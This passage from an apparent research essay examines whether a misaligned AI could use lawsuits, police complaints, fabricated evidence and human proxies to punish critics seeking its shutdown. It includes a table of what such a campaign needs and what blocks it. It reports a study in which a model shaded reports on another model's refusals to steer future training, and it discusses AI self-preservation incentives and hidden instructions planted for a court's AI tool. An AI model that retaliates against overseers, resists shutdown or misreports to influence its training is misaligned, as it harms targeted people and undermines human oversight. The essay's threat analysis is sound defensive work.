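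There is also some evidence that a model's report can depend on how it expects people to use the report. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that other model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When told that "no" answers would help train the labelled behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered yes in 85.6% of calls. When told that "yes" answers would do this, it answered yes in 16.7%.

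Under a stricter definition of following instructions, the first figure fell to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable answer. The researchers picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the same models may be more reliable on other subjects. But anyone who receives an AI system's report of wrongdoing would be wise to read the original documents before acting on its summary.

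## How far the precedent applies to an AI without state power

An AI that wanted somebody punished could start the same procedures that private instigators start now, or get people to start them, and officials acting in good faith might then impose the punishment. The AI would not need to control a court or a police force. On this view, private lawfare is the closest precedent for how a misaligned AI without state power could harm specific people, such as a researcher who wants it shut down or a journalist who has noticed what it is doing.

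### Who has argued this

Few people have defended this exact claim in print. *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, an essay on a personal website, comes closest. It argues that a misaligned AI would find the legal system more useful than weapons, and could bring strategic lawsuits or get human proxies to file claims and draft legislation. But the AI in the essay goes to court to win rights for itself, and eventually legal personhood, rather than to punish anyone. Three chatbots from 2025, asked for the essay how they would pursue legal recognition, settled on a strategy and drafted a court petition. Chatbots could therefore already produce the paperwork on request, but this is not evidence that they would do so unasked.

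Other work on AI takeover discusses the manipulation of institutions but not complaints or lawsuits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes AI assistants that manipulate their users and take over more and more decisions, until they effectively control large companies. *The AI risk repository* (2024) includes an AI that persuades people to transfer property or legal statuses to entities it controls. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) comes closer, because it is about pressure on particular people. In one of its examples, an AI finds compromising information about an employee of the company that runs it and uses this to pressure the employee directly, without involving a court or regulator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that does not require an AI to single anyone out. In this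 scenario, governments and companies stop serving people because they no longer depend on human work.

Law professor Peter Salib argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that developers will switch off or retrain AI systems whose goals they dislike, which gives those systems an incentive to resist. Anyone who calls for a system to be switched off would then be its opponent. But the same incentive gives the system a reason to avoid attention, and suing a critic would attract it.

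### What each method needs

Instigators need some or all of six things, and an AI could supply some of them much more easily than others.

| Requirement | What an AI could supply | Where it would need a human proxy | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cheap research and drafting | Court fees, lawyers and deposits, unless someone has given it funds | Security for costs, paid in advance |
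| Legal standing | None of its own | A person or company with a claim | Dismissal of claims by people with no stake in the matter |
| Verified identity | An invented name, where nobody checks | Wherever the institution asks for documents | Identity checks |
| Human signature | The text to sign | A plaintiff, lawyer or witness | Penalties for the person who signs |
| Willing official | A persuasive file, or published accusations that officials find for themselves | Often nobody | A reviewer who sees the original evidence and hears from the target |
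| Time | Almost any amount | Hearings and interviews in person | Early dismissal, and grouping of repeated complaints |

A lawsuit requires more than a complaint to a regulator or the police. In American federal courts, a lawyer or an unrepresented plaintiff has to sign each filing, and a company can appear only through a lawyer. An AI would need someone with a claim of their own, much as Peter Thiel needed Hulk Hogan to sue Gawker. It might find one easily, since many people already ask chatbots what to do about a grievance. A widely used system could encourage people to sue when their opponent was one of its critics, and advise patience otherwise, without ever filing anything itself. Each piece of advice could be reasonable, so detecting the bias would require comparing many conversations, which the system's developer could do but few outsiders could.

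Complaints to police and regulators require less, often not even a name, but officials may never read them. For example, a spam filter stopped the false murder tip from a Claude model. Fabricated evidence may get further. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a Florida woman who was reportedly jailed in 2024 after her ex-boyfriend submitted a screenshot of text messages, allegedly made with AI, as proof that she had violated her bond. A later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes false reports of burglary and sexual battery, also in Florida, supported by a ChatGPT image of a man who did not exist. People, not AI systems, made the accusations in these cases.

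Swatting requires little more than a convincing call. Fear of prison may not restrain an AI, but most of the other safeguards apply after the call, such as officers phoning the occupants before surrounding a house. Those should work equally well whether a person or an AI made the call.

### What cheap legal text has done to the courts

Chatbots have made court papers much easier to write since late 2022, so the courts offer some evidence of what happens when more people can make formal accusations. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. About 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer for almost two decades, but the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, and the count for 2026 had reached 29,323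 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Most of it was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, while patent and securities cases hardly changed.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared prisoners' cases with everyone else's, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, the share of non-prisoners' cases without lawyers had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. All three studies use federal court records, so they are not fully independent.

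None of them proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to cuts at federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who couldn't afford to. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out these causes, because credit card debt and weaker consumer protection also affect free people more than prisoners. But hardship alone doesn't seem to fully explain the increase, because in Zhang and colleagues' figures the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, including the 2008 financial crisis. *A Response* says the share reached 14% after that crisis, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

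It is also hard to tell which filings AI wrote. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of Californian complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their detectors against filings that judges had criticised for fictitious citations, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara County complaints they examined. The exact share is uncertain, but both studies found that it has grown quickly.

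#### Do these cases cost the defendants more?

Complaints that look AI-written do badly. Cohen-Sasson found that they contained about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than other recent complaints by people without lawyers, but they won no more often. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. About 48% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. This mostly helps defendants, because a case that ends early usually costs less.

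Other evidence is less reassuring. Shah and Levy found that cases without lawyers end no sooner than before, while the average number of docket entries, such as motions and orders, in the first 180 days had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 by mid-2025. Someone has to read these entries and often answer them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that some people use AI to produce many impressive-looking filings with no sound basis, which raises defence costs and the pressure to settle. The firm has an interest in saying so, but its warning fits the economics of nuisance suits. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, so poor odds did not keep people from suing.

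These studies do not count how many of the new suits are against critics, and most of the suits probably have nothing to do with silencing anyone. Habitual litigants do not seem to be behind the complaints that look AI-written. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of these came from people new to his sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. Many of these plaintiffs may have honest grievances that they could not previously afford to bring to court.

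AI is also better at starting a case than at running one. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in one test of legal agents. That limit may not last long. Better tools would also help targets answer a complaint or draft an anti-SLAPP motion, but targets would still have to spend time on the case.

#### Invented citations and the courts' response

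Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about court filings in which AI invented material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by November 2026. But the quarterly count has fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models, and does not think invented citations are a major problem.

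As models stop citing cases that do not exist, judges will lose an easy sign that nobody checked a filing, and will have to read more closely to recognise weak claims.

So far, courts have mainly put pressure on the people who sign court filings. American judges have fined at least 24 people without lawyers over AI-assisted filings since mid-2023, one of them $1,500, according to TechRound. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A California bill, as the state Assembly rewrote it in 2026, proposed that lawyers disclose any use of generative AI in court filings, according to ComplexDiscovery. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)).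 Judges there have also criticised lawyers for relying on unchecked AI output.

These measures make people more careful with AI, but they work only when there is a person to embarrass or fine. They also don't stop anyone from using filings with accurate citations to exhaust a critic.

### Can an AI be a party to a case?

An AI system cannot sue in its own name and has no legal duties, because the law does not treat it as a person. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to, since no laws apply to it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) still expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that make contracts and go to court when someone breaks one, as in his example of agents working for a start-up company.

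Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that existing law already allows software to control a company with no people behind it. A founder sets up a limited liability company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then leaves. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but only the software directs it. Many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this, or that two such companies could own each other.

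In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. He thought such companies would do best at crime and other antisocial activities, because nobody in charge of them would fear punishment. Owning a company would also give software an identity to hide behind. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another.

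In the same year, Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to interpret them as giving software the powers of a person. Some laws are also plainly against this, such as Delaware's requirement that a corporation's directors be human. But *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy* notes that Wyoming, Tennessee, Vermont and Utah let organisations run by blockchain software register as companies.

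The dispute may matter less for lawfare than it seems. Even if Bayern is right, the company he describes would need a human lawyer to appear in an American federal court. If he is wrong, an AI could get much the same result from a company whose human owner doesn't monitor what it does.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to create such companies deliberately. Humans would own an "A-corp" and AI systems would run it. It could hold property and litigate in its own name, and every official act would carry a digital certificate linking the act to the owners. A target could then find out whom to sue, and the company would have property to lose. But the proposal would remove one of the main obstacles in the table, because an A-corp could bring its own claims. Legislators who adopt the idea could limit what an A-corp may sue over, for instance by excluding defamation.

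### Deterrence and liability

Costs orders and perjury charges work because people don't want to lose money or go to prison. An AI cannot go to prison and may own nothing. Arbel and colleagues think that penalties could still influence an AI, since almost any goal requires money and computing power, but a court would have to aim the penalty at the right system. That is difficult when AI systems can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear. In their opening example, a household AI creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and three months later nobody can work out which system decided to use a defence contractor's network.

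Some safeguards, such as security for costs and early dismissal, stop the case itself and do not depend on fear of punishment, so they should work about as well against an AI as against a property developer. Penalties at the end of a case affect only the human proxy, who may have a good defence, because someone who signs a false statement after being deceived by an AI has not knowingly lied. In that situation, the penalties would be little threat to either the proxy or the AI.

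An AI could also pose as many people. In Brazil, more than 100 members of a church sued one reporter, but each was a real person who had to attend a hearing. An AI could write 100 complaints without repeating phrases that would reveal a single author, but it could not supply 100 plaintiffs to attend the hearings. It could still submit complaints under 100 names through online forms that don't check them.

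An AI may leave better evidence than a person does, because developers can record what their models write, including plans. It took an FBI raid to find the Church of Scientology's plan to frame Paulette Cooper. But records help only if somebody keeps and reads them. No single company could see everything the agent MJ Rathbun did, and people who run a model on their own computers can delete its records.

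A target can seek compensation from the operator or developer, but the law is unsettled. Kolt mentions the difficulty of holding a company's founder liable for what autonomous agents do on the company's behalf. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable for defects. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a critic could not normally use it to recover legal costs. Operators and developers still have more to lose than an AI does, and clearer liability would give them a reason to watch for this kind of behaviour.

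Developers could also train AI systems to obey the law, as Kolt and others propose in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). That would rule out hoax calls, forged evidence and false statements to police. But much private lawfare is legal, so an AI that obeyed every law could still help somebody file one accurate complaint after another against the same critic. The paper acknowledges part of this problem when it says its approach depends on the law covering the conduct. Developers could cover more cases with a rule against starting proceedings that no user has asked for, like the rules OpenAI and Anthropic already have for reports to outsiders.

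### Would the accusations succeed?

The precedent is weaker if institutions reliably correct false accusations. In the cases described earlier, they corrected many, including Thammakaset's in Thailand, but often only after years.

Some errors also go uncorrected. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the plaintiff by default. In 4% of them, the filings had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. The court is supposed to review such filings itself, so this suggests that a court catches fewer errors when no opponent points them out. Critics who can afford a lawyer are in less danger than people who never respond, perhaps because they don't understand the letter they received.

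AI could also help courts. In the same study, people who used an AI assistant made up to 62% fewer errors on some checks and worked up to 34% faster. But software that reads filings can be a target. Atherton's later roundup lists a May 2026 petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI tool.

The need for a willing official is a more serious limit. The Foundation Against Terrorism lost much of its power in Guatemala after a change of attorney general, and American immigration officials began using Canary Mission's profiles only after a change of government. An AI would probably have much less success against people whom no official wanted to punish. Wirecard and the Scientologists did fool officials who had no wish to help them, but Wirecard was a respected company and the Scientologists had planted physical evidence.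 An AI might find it easier to choose targets whom officials already dislike. In that case the officials would deserve most of the blame, and replacing them would do more good than controlling the AI.

This objection assumes that the AI stays outside the institution. A police officer in England gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence", according to Bot Mutiny. West Midlands Police reportedly relied on false information from Copilot when they considered banning an Israeli football club's fans from a match, according to Atherton's earlier roundup. Copilot had no aims of its own in either case, but an official who relies on an AI's summary can act on the AI's aims without sharing them. Kolt expects AI agents to do more of the work of writing and enforcing law. If they do, private lawfare will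 be a poor guide to the danger, because its instigators have to persuade institutions from outside.

### Spies and hired firms

In some ways, covert operations by intelligence services resemble what an AI might do more closely than lawsuits do. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO against groups it considered subversive, and its agents sent anonymous letters to people's employers and spouses. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used rumours and informers to ruin dissidents' careers and friendships, often without the victims knowing who was responsible. Both agencies could invent identities and work patiently for years, and neither had much reason to fear the courts. But they belonged to the state and could call on other parts of it, so their record is weak evidence of what an AI could do without that help.

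Hired firms are a closer precedent, because their clients can be private and stay hidden. In 2016 lawyers for the film producer Harvey Weinstein hired Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence company, whose agents used false identities to approach an actress who was preparing to accuse him and a journalist investigating him. Such firms can also fake public support. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Firms working for a campaign funded by broadband companies had generated about 8.5 million of them, and a single student had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. The comments concerned a rule rather than a critic, and the agency did not have to act on any of them, but they show how easily one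 person can pass as millions of people when an institution does not check who is writing to it.

Covert operations are therefore the closer precedent for how an AI might hide and multiply. Private lawfare better explains how an accusation becomes an arrest or a ruinous legal bill. The Scientologists' campaign against Cooper combined the two and may be the closest single case. It needed committed members who could obtain her fingerprints. An AI would have to find people willing to do similar work, and any of them could go to the police.
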